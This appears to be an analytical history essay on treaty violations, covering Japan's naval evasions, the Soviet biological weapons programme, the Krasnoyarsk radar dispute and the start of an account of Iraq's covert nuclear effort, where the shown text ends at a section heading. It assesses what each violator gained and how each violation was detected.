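The rules on aircraft carriers had more loopholes. The Washington treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons toward a country's allowance, so in 1929 Japan began building a smaller one, Ryujo. The London treaty then counted carriers of every size, but it exempted naval auxiliaries that were slow, lightly armed and unable to land aircraft. Japan therefore built submarine tenders with hulls suitable for a flight deck, which it could convert into carriers in about a year. Three of these ships, Taigei, Tsurugizaki and Takasaki, became the carriers Ryuho, Shoho and Zuiho between 1940 and 1942.

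It is doubtful that all of them qualified for the exemption. It applied only to ships designed for 20 knots or less, and Tsurugizaki and Takasaki had hulls meant for much higher speeds.

Japan did not violate the treaties by building the liners, because it started them after the treaties had ended. In the late 1930s the navy paid much of the cost of two large passenger ships on condition that it could convert them in wartime. It took them over before they were finished, and they entered service in 1942 as the carriers Junyo and Hiyo. The same arrangement ten years earlier would probably have violated Article XIV of the Washington treaty, which prohibited peacetime preparations to convert merchant ships into warships, except for strengthening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches.

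### Yamato was not a violation

Japan did not violate the Washington treaty by building Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, though popular accounts sometimes treat the ship as its greatest act of cheating. Yamato displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, while the treaty had allowed 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. But Japan laid the ship down in November 1937, ten months after the treaty had ended. Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, as Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, recounts. Japanese designers began work on the ship at about that time, which the treaty allowed because it limited only what a navy could build or acquire.

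A short essay from the Hoover Institution lists Japan among the states that "bent or broke" the naval limits of 1930 or 1936. This is fair for the 1930 treaty, but Japan never signed the 1936 treaty, so it could not have broken it.

Japan kept Yamato secret by screening the building dock from view and hiding the calibre of the guns. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked whether Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and it declined to answer. They concluded that it was and raised their own limit that June. If Japan had still been bound by a treaty, staying silent might have been harder, and it would have needed to give a false figure, as it did for Mogami.

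### How much the extra tonnage was worth

The twelve cruisers in the table were overweight by a total of just under 20,000 tons. Four older heavy cruisers and Ryujo were also heavier than declared, which adds perhaps 6,000 tons. The treaties allowed Japan about 763,000 tons across all categories, so the hidden weight was between 3 and 4 per cent of its permitted fleet. Including two larger carriers, Soryu and Hiryu, raises the figure to about 5 per cent. Japan understated their weight too, but completed them after the limits had lapsed.

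American shipbuilding soon dwarfed these amounts. In May 1938 Congress authorised an increase of about 20 per cent in the navy's combat tonnage, or roughly 265,000 tons. In July 1940, after the fall of France, it authorised another 1,325,000 tons. The 1940 increase alone was about fifty times the tonnage that Japan had hidden by the end of 1936, and far more than Japan's whole treaty fleet. Congress was responding to visible wars in Asia and Europe, so it did not need to know that Japan's cruisers exceeded the treaty limits.

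Those ships took years to build, however, and most of the ones authorised in 1940 did not join the fleet until 1943 or later, so Japan could fight on better terms in 1941 and 1942. Critics of arms control have blamed the naval treaties for leaving the United States unprepared. Arms Control Wonk describes this argument but says that Washington still reacted slowly after Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, seven years before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The delay arose because the United States was slow to build after Japan's announcement, and more accurate figures for Japan's cruisers would have done little to shorten it.

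The best evidence that cheating helped Japan in battle comes from the Java Sea in February 1942. Nachi and Haguro, two cruisers of the overweight Myoko class, led a force that met American, British, Dutch and Australian ships trying to stop the invasion of Java. Their long-range gunfire was unimpressive, but their torpedoes sank a Dutch destroyer and then two Dutch cruisers, one with the Allied commander aboard. Torpedoes were among the additions that had taken the Myoko design over the treaty limit. On 1 March the whole class helped destroy the British cruiser Exeter and two destroyers.

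Japan could have carried the torpedoes on its cruisers without cheating by accepting fewer guns or less armour, and its destroyers carried the same weapon. The Allied force was also badly coordinated and had only twelve working 8-inch guns against twenty on the two Japanese cruisers. The violation may have made a victory easier, but it is hard to argue that it decided the campaign. Hiraga's warning about torpedoes also proved sound. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American bombs set fire to Mogami's sister ship Mikuma, which sank after its own torpedoes exploded.

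## What did the Soviet Union gain from its secret biological weapons programme?

From the early 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1975 the programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, whose final text Soviet diplomats had helped to write. Its hidden laboratories and factories looked much like those where other countries made vaccines, so the violation would have been harder for inspectors to recognise than those of Germany and Japan, whose tanks and warship tonnages could have been counted or measured by anyone with a right of entry.

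### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or sicken people, livestock or crops. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had already abandoned its programme, proposed a treaty, and Moscow dropped its objections in 1971. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The British draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspection. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted both.

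The Convention still lets parties grow dangerous microbes to develop vaccines, so the same work can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose and scale, and nobody has a right to inspect it. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Convention now has 189 parties but still relies on good faith and voluntary annual declarations, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1995, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

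### Why Moscow expanded its programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving little, and some defence officials thought the country's growing nuclear arsenal had made it unnecessary. But the Communist Party leadership under Leonid Brezhnev then approved a massive expansion, which Leitenberg dates to the end of 1971.

The documents on that decision are still secret. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas reconstructed what they could from interviews with former Soviet scientists, and published the fullest history of the programme in 2012. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision largely to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's highest body. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind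 because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the pseudoscientist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics until 1964. Ovchinnikov apparently concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up only if genetics promised weapons. He supposedly said, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s and needed a reason to keep it going, which genetic engineering provided.

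The programme could be presented as a response to an American threat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. This was false, but an American deception operation had encouraged the idea. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading reports about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, they used a double agent to claim that it was secretly continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

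It is unclear whether the deception influenced Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 book, reports that the deception "may have reinforced" a belief that Moscow already held. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee documents that never mention the operation. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission proves little about a decision made in 1971, and few of the people he could interview would have known how the leadership reached it. A better reason to think the effect was small is that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own motives for wanting the programme, and would probably have found other evidence of an American threat without the double agent.

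### Biopreparat and the military

In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that was supposed to develop medicines and vaccines. Many of its plants did make pharmaceutical and veterinary products, which helped disguise their other work. The 15th Directorate of the General Staff, a small military office, funded and supervised Biopreparat. Altogether the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

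The staff estimates below come from Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Smithson, an American consultant, visited sixteen of the facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of their scientists. The last number is her total of about 65,000 minus the other estimates.

| Organisation | Main work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Research, development and reserve production under civilian cover | about 30,000 |
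| Ministry of Defence | Direction, weapons development, field testing and production | about 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against livestock and crops | about 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health, Academy of Sciences and others | Research, including the search for useful pathogens | about 10,000 |

These figures draw heavily on the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. The staff total runs to tens of thousands if it includes everyone employed at the participating institutes, but would be far smaller if it included only those who knew what the work was for. Vector, a large virology institute in Siberia, had a staff of about 4,200, of whom only about thirty were cleared to know that its purpose was offensive.

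Earlier American and Soviet biological weapons used natural strains or strains that scientists had improved by selection. The new programme aimed to use genetic engineering to make microbes deadlier, hardier and better able to resist drugs, overcome vaccines and escape diagnosis.

The Soviet Union also prepared for breakout. Stored weapons spoil, so it kept at least seven or eight reserve plants as well. Together, the plants could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. Japan's convertible ships had mostly complied with the naval treaties, but the Convention also prohibited this kind of preparation.

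### From Sverdlovsk to the trilateral talks

In April 1979 a military institute in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) accidentally released anthrax spores because staff had not replaced a ventilation filter. The spores killed more than sixty people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, moved the patients to a military hospital and let nobody attend the funerals.

By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources. One, a physician, had learned from doctors treating the victims that the symptoms did not fit infection from meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations asked the Soviet government for an explanation at least six times. Soviet diplomats replied that such questions were damaging the Convention, and between 1986 and 1988 Soviet health officials defended the meat explanation in Geneva and the United States. Meanwhile, the United States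 had lost credibility over "yellow rain", its disputed claim that the Soviet Union had supplied toxin weapons for use in South-East Asia.

Britain and the United States got proof of the programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it to their officials. The two governments protested to Moscow in the spring of 1990 and raised the matter as many as fifteen times by July 1991. They did this privately, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whose position was already precarious. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Since 1986 the Politburo had been discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme.

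In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, the president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted that the offensive programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and to dismiss the officials who had run it, but he left them in their posts. More insiders defected that year, including Alibek, the most senior. The United States and Britain were convinced that the work was still going on, and in September they persuaded Russia to sign a trilateral statement promising access to its military laboratories.

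The consequences for Moscow of being caught were years of mostly private protest, followed by foreign aid. Western teams visited some sites, but Russian negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules and definitions before the teams could enter the military ones. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad in return. The talks ended in 1996 with the three main military laboratories still closed to Western teams. Biopreparat's sites did open, because American and European programmes were paying to convert them to civilian work.

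### Why it stayed hidden for so long

More than fourteen years passed between the Convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. American satellites were of little use in detecting the programme. Smithson explains that a biological weapons plant has few distinctive features on the outside, and its fermenters are the same kind used to make drugs, dairy products and alcohol.

Secrecy within the programme was also unusually strict. Biopreparat's institutes used civilian research as their public cover and told many of their own staff that they were working on defences against an American attack. Only the small group with the highest clearance learned that the work was offensive. Scientists who objected had no free press or independent court to turn to, and the state let only a trusted few travel abroad.

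Western intelligence on the programme was poor. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe US intelligence on Soviet biological activities as "meager and often of dubious value during 1970-1979" and only a little better in the following decade. In 1969, shortly before the Soviet leadership decided to expand the programme, the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons.

However, the programme was less well hidden after Sverdlovsk, which gave Washington good reason to suspect a violation only four years after the Convention took effect. For the next ten years Washington lacked proof, and it could not get any without access to the sites. Inspectors might have helped. Smithson points out that United Nations teams later exposed a biological programme in Iraq despite similar camouflage, but those teams had powers that the Convention gives to nobody. The first Western visitors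 to tour Soviet sites, in 1991, already knew from Pasechnik what to look for, and their hosts still lied about what they were seeing. Without a defector's help, routine inspections would probably have raised suspicions more often than they resolved them.

### What the weapons could have done

Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested thirteen agents and the means to deliver them, but its stockpiles still held only older strains that had not been genetically modified. The weapons produced by two decades of genetic engineering became ready just as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

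Delivery was the weak point. The military had spray tanks for medium bombers and bombs that scattered bomblets. The bomber assigned to the task, the Ilyushin Il-28, was a 1940s design. None of this could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. He infers that the targets would have been in Europe or China.

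The purpose of the weapons is also uncertain. Scientists interviewed by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that the military might have planned to spread disease among the survivors of a nuclear war, disable the defenders of NATO ports and airfields without wrecking the facilities, or offset China's advantage in numbers. Zilinskas calls these educated conjectures, since none of the scientists had clearance to see war plans. Spreading disease among survivors in the United States would have required a long-range delivery system that, according to Leitenberg's evidence, did not exist.

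Zilinskas mentions another sign that the weapons had little place in Soviet strategy. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners and analysts about military strategy, and the word "biological" never appears in the two volumes of results. Zilinskas plausibly attributes this to secrecy, but if most of the General Staff did not know about a weapon, it could hardly have had much part in their plans.

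Smithson takes the programme's military role much more seriously. Relying largely on Alibek, she describes a doctrine that assigned each agent to a type of target. Smallpox and plague were strategic weapons for use against American and other NATO targets in a total war, and in 1988 the Soviet Union assigned them to the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile with multiple warheads. Other agents were meant to incapacitate reinforcements behind the front. Alibek also claimed the Soviet Union made about twenty tons of smallpox agent a year. If he was right, American cities faced a threat unknown to their government, which had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972. Zilinskas is more cautious about doctrine, but thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for the livestock and crop diseases that the programme had also turned into weapons.

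The evidence is against Alibek's claim about the missile. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that "No SS-18 ICBM bomblet delivery system was ever completed" and that nobody ever tested one. The claim does not appear in Alibek's debriefings either. His account of production has more support. The CIA and the US Defense Department thought he exaggerated the quantities, but Western visitors to the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan were astonished by its capacity, and Leitenberg estimated the reserve plants' capacity at thousands of tons. So the Soviet Union could probably have produced enormous amounts of agent, but had only limited means of using it.

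The violation was militarily significant, because even the old bombers might have caused terrible epidemics in a war in Europe or against China. But it was far from decisive. The Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads that could destroy the same targets within minutes, whereas an epidemic takes days to develop and may spread to the attacker's own side. The hidden weapons also could not deter anyone or win concessions, because Moscow had to deny having them, so they would have been useful only in a war that never happened.

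The United States had also lost less than the realist argument assumes. It gave up its own biological weapons before the Convention existed, because it thought they had little military use, so the Convention did not take away anything it wanted to keep. However, believing that the Soviet Union had also given up its biological weapons gave the United States less reason to prepare defences.

The clearest gains went to people inside the Soviet Union. Ovchinnikov and his colleagues got money for molecular biology, and Smirnov's branch of the military survived. In the winter of 1987, according to Smithson, Gorbachev approved another five-year plan worth a billion dollars.

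### What Washington believes now

After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia went back on Yeltsin's admission, and it now maintains that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. In 2012 Putin included "genetic" weapons in a list of future arms, which alarmed Leitenberg and Zilinskas, though they acknowledge that outsiders cannot know what the closed military laboratories do. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of violating the Convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

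Without inspections, even an ordinary laboratory death can revive the suspicion. In October 2026 a young worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of pneumonia. Callaway's *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears, but Russia says no* reports that Russian officials found no infection connected with her work, but that American experts want Russia to release more data. Nobody has linked the death to weapons research.

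The American government's judgement is firmer than the historians'. In 2022 it found that Russia was failing to comply with the Convention, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported. Its latest published finding is in the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). According to CBN's *U.S. Presses Moscow for Answers After Mysterious Death at Russian Pathogen*, the department concluded that Russia still maintains an "offensive biological warfare program".

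## What did the Soviet Union gain from the Krasnoyarsk radar?

The Soviet Union broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by building a radar station north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The station was too big to hide, with the taller of its two main buildings standing 86 metres high. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran during the same years, was hard to detect because its buildings looked ordinary. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the radar breach and undid it, which violators rarely do.

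### Why the treaty restricted radars

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each superpower two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptor launchers per site. Its American supporters thought a crisis would be less dangerous if both countries remained vulnerable to retaliation, since neither would then have a reason to strike first.

A nationwide missile defence needs interceptors, launchers, small radars to guide the interceptors, and large radars that track warheads from far away and pass on the data. A state could make the smaller items in secret, store them and deploy them quickly. But the largest Soviet radars took about five to seven years to build, according to an estimate that Koch and colleagues quote, so the treaty's drafters treated such radars as an early sign of breakout.

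The ABM Treaty's negotiators could not ban large radars outright, because both countries relied on them to warn of a nuclear attack. Article VI(b), quoted in Nitze and Timbie's 1988 memorandum *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, instead prohibited new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Unlike a coastal radar facing the sea, a radar deep inland that looks across the country can follow warheads towards their targets and help interceptors find them.

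The treaty did not restrict satellite-tracking radars in this way, although the two kinds can look alike. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve large radars built for other purposes, and then only for advance notice of them. The Soviet side refused both requests.

### A radar in the wrong place

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan to modernise its early-warning network, partly by building a new radar near Krasnoyarsk (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). The site was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, so both its location and its direction broke the rule.

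The radar faced that way because the existing network had a gap in the north-east that missiles from American submarines in the Pacific could have flown through. According to former Soviet officials, whose accounts Koch and colleagues summarise, the planners first chose Norilsk, in the far north, where a radar could have closed the gap legally. But building on Norilsk's permafrost would have been difficult and expensive, and the site lacked the necessary road and rail links. The officials said the government knew the Krasnoyarsk site would violate the treaty but doubted that Washington would see it as more than a technical breach.

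The decision reportedly went through normal channels. Two ministries and the commission that oversaw military industry proposed the radar, the Politburo approved it, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, knew about it.

### Discovery and the cover story

American intelligence found the radar in satellite photographs in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analysed the photographs, compared the site with similar ones and estimated in *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) that construction had begun two to two and a half years before the discovery. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985) attributed the late discovery to cloud and the long Arctic night. The delay embarrassed American officials, who had expected to spot any such project quickly. But the radar was still years from working, and the analysts thought even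 its exterior would not be complete before 1986.

The United States raised the matter that autumn in the joint commission that handled compliance questions. Soviet delegates replied that the radar would track objects in space and that nobody could judge whether it complied until it began to operate.

The radar's design made this explanation hard to believe. A radar for tracking satellites has to cover most of the sky, which the Soviet Union achieved elsewhere by combining antennas tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. The antennas at Krasnoyarsk were all tilted at 20 degrees, the same angle as on Soviet early-warning radars.

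Some officials in Moscow privately accepted the American view. In an internal note of 24 December, Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for space purposes, which they disputed.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the site with their advisers. They found two unfinished shells and concluded that the radar was meant for early warning and was poorly suited to tracking satellites or directing a missile defence. They also argued that it was too far from completion to count as a violation yet. Koch and colleagues rightly reject that argument. The rule was meant to provide years of warning by exposing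 a forbidden radar during construction, and a party that waited until the radar was working would have lost that warning. In October Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced a halt to construction.

### Battle management or cheaper early warning?

American agencies agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about why the Soviet Union had put it there. Defense Department officials thought the Soviet Union had chosen the site for battle management, which means tracking incoming warheads, directing interceptors towards them and judging which warheads have been destroyed. The radar was close to important missile bases. Combined with the legal radars around the edge of the country, it might have supported a nationwide missile defence. From 1985, the Reagan administration cited the radar in public reports, along with several charges that were more doubtful, as a sign that Moscow might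 be preparing such a defence.

The CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986), as quoted by Koch and colleagues, concluded that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. CIA officials did not rule out a role in missile defence, because the radar could have sent tracking data to other radars that guided interceptors. But Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told a senator in writing that such a defence would depend on a few "potentially quite vulnerable" installations (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). He explained that these radars were large, fixed targets and that nuclear explosions might black them out. He added that analysts disagreed about how well the Krasnoyarsk radar would suit a missile defence.

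The Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment and construction suggest that it was built for early warning rather than missile defence. Podvig gives a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres for radars of this type, compared with about 10 centimetres for the older radars of Moscow's missile defence. Shorter wavelengths allow more precise tracking and are less susceptible to blackout from nuclear explosions. The congressional visitors also found that the station had windows on most floors, had no protection against nuclear blast and depended on outside power. These would have been strange choices for a station that had to keep working during a nuclear attack.

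A third explanation combines the two purposes. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985), the physicist Michael Lewis suggested that Moscow wanted a hedge against an American first strike. About three-quarters of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, and the United States was preparing to deploy a submarine missile, the Trident D-5, accurate enough to destroy many of those missiles. The Soviet Union could start with the radar, the part of a missile defence that took longest to build, and add interceptors later if it needed them.

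This is hard to disprove, because a warning radar in that position could somewhat help a missile defence whatever its builders intended. But if the planners did at first prefer Norilsk, battle management was probably not their aim. That story comes from former officials who had reason to make the violation look innocent, but it fits the gap in the network, the angle of the antennas and the wavelength. The Soviet Union most likely broke the treaty to get early warning more cheaply.

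### The countercharge about Thule and Fylingdales

From October 1985 Soviet negotiators responded by accusing the United States of a violation too. The United States was replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, with phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Neither site was on the edge of American territory. The Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at both sites.

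Washington replied that the treaty exempted the two sites because they already had radars in 1972, and that it was only modernising those radars. The treaty's wording partly supported this argument, since Article VI(b) restricted only radars deployed "in the future".

The two sides argued about this in September 1988, in talks recorded in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary's Meeting with Shevardnadze*. Viktor Karpov, a Soviet arms negotiator, said that none of the five radars at the two sites in 1972 was a phased array. He said the new ones far exceeded a limit on the capacity of such radars abroad, though the United States could have built them legally in Connecticut. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, offered to drop the complaint if Soviet experts visited Thule and found no violation. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told him that "what you see is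 not as important as what we say" and did not take up the offer.

The Soviet complaint was legally arguable, because Article VI(b) did not specify whether a much more capable radar at an old site counted as a new deployment. It was weaker on military grounds, because the American radars were far from the cities and missile bases that a nationwide defence would have needed to protect, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar faced across Soviet territory. The complaint won Moscow no concessions, and the United States finished both radars. By September 1988 Gorbachev's latest offer on Krasnoyarsk no longer depended on the American radars, though Shevardnadze was still complaining about them a year later.

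### From bargaining to dismantling

Moscow also tried to use Krasnoyarsk to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme begun in 1983, aimed at the kind of nationwide defence that the treaty prohibited. In *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) advised the Soviet leadership to offer, as a last resort, to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

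In September 1988 Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. Shultz objected that the Soviet Union could easily convert such a centre back into a radar station. Nitze and Timbie proposed that under any settlement the site must lose its capacity for early warning, and rebuilding it must take as long as the treaty's drafters had intended. Both antennas and their buildings would therefore have to be removed, but the power supply might stay. Karpov had suggested replacing the transmitter's antenna with a dish, but Nitze and Timbie pointed out that some dish radars could also provide early warning.

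A year later the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*. He implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders. He also claimed that the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out, the newspaper reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

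Koch and colleagues do not believe Shevardnadze, because the Politburo had approved the radar and he had signed the advice of November 1987. Katayev's note supports their view, since it shows the party's staff had conceded the breach almost three years before the speech.

Dismantling was slow, and by February 1993 the receiver building still had five of its nineteen storeys. The United States had agreed in principle to let Russia turn the remains into a furniture factory but saw no sign that Russia ever did.

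### A poor bargain

The Soviet Union got no military benefit from the radar, which never operated. Podvig argues that even a finished radar would have added little, because the only American missiles that could exploit the gap in the north-east were Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific, which were not accurate enough for a disarming first strike. Russia left the gap open for decades. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002, after the United States withdrew, and Russia was then free to build early-warning radars inland. In December 2017 it put a new one into full service at Yeniseysk, in the same district as the demolished station.

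The violation might have saved money compared with building at Norilsk, but the Soviet Union paid for a huge station and then had to pay to demolish it. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* (1987) said that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally.

The United States did not need to rush a military response. In 1985 Kenneth Adelman, the head of its arms control agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security, and the Defense Department had not asked for extra money to offset them. Lewis considered the treaty a success in this respect because it had exposed the cheating long before the radar could matter in a war.

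The political damage to Moscow was larger. Both houses of Congress condemned the radar almost unanimously. In May 1986 Reagan, citing Soviet violations in general, stopped observing the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty. In August 1988 the United States declared that it could not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar existed.

It is unclear how much the radar delayed that treaty, known as START, because the dispute over SDI also held up the talks. The United States also did not always carry out its threats to withhold new agreements over violations. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. The two countries signed START in July 1991, when the radar was only partly dismantled.

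The damage to Soviet credibility is easier to see. Throughout the 1980s Moscow presented itself as the defender of the ABM Treaty against Reagan's plans while breaking the treaty in Siberia. Shevardnadze pointed out this contradiction in his speech to parliament.

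## How far did Iraq get in secret, and what did it keep?

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that international inspectors visited regularly. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, lost a war and had to admit inspectors with much greater powers.

### What Iraq had promised

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968 as a state without nuclear weapons, so it had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and accept safeguards on it. The treaty allows members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, but Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by processing uranium it had not declared, and broke the treaty by trying to build a bomb.

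The safeguards agreement covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, but the inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) explains that governments expected NPT members to keep their word and did not ask the IAEA to look for hidden work. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, calls this a mistake of the whole international community. At Tuwaitha, inspectors checked the reactors and their fuel while Iraq did secret research in undeclared buildings on the same site.

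These inspections were also very small. Garry Dillon, of the IAEA team that later investigated Iraq, made a rough cost comparison in a 2002 collection from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. He assumed ten person-days of inspection a year at $10,000 each, or $1 million for the 1980s. Iraq may have spent as much as $5 billion on its programme in that time. According to the IAEA factsheet *Iraq, Republic of*, Iraq also sat on the agency's governing board throughout the decade.

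Iraq had made weaker promises about chemical and biological weapons. It belonged to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans their use in war but not their possession, and it broke that ban in the 1980s by attacking Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents. No treaty then in force banned making chemical weapons, since the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature only in 1993. Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991. Until then, international lawyers would generally have expected Iraq not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the ban itself did not bind it. Of Iraq's weapons programmes, only the nuclear one was cheating in the strict sense before 1991. From April 1991, hiding any of these weapons was cheating, because Iraq had accepted a Security Council resolution that required it to give them all up.

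### From Osirak to secret enrichment

In 1976 Iraq bought a research reactor called Osirak from France. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, because the Israeli government was convinced Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Iraqi scientists had estimated the reactor could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high, and Israeli ones about four times as high. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so at those rates the reactor, which was under safeguards, would have taken between one and four years to make the plutonium for a first weapon.

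The strike may have made the problem worse. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the secret programme, told inspectors that Iraq could not have carried out its enrichment plans without the attack. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on newer Iraqi sources and concludes that the bombing triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the strike substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraqi officials had an interest in blaming Israel, and Albright notes that their scientists were already studying enrichment before 1981. But the attack clearly moved the effort from a reactor that inspectors would have visited to plants they did not know about.

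Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs uranium with about 90 per cent. In late 1981 Iraq chose electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) as its main method of enrichment. An EMIS machine turns a uranium compound into charged particles and fires them through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve than the rest, so a separate collector can catch it.

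The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology. It suited Iraq because the machines were large and had no fast-moving parts, and export controls did not cover the main equipment. Iraq planned two plants, at Al Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, each meant to produce 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Al Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule by August 1990. According to figures Iraq supplied in 1996, the plant produced about 120 grams of enriched uranium in its best month.

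A rival group at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, worked on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Its leader had fallen out with Jafar and won the support of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the arms industry. Kamel's contacts put the group in touch with German centrifuge experts, and from 1988 it progressed quickly. It built a working centrifuge but was still a few years from having a 1,000-centrifuge plant, which it expected to produce 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year.

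### The crash programme

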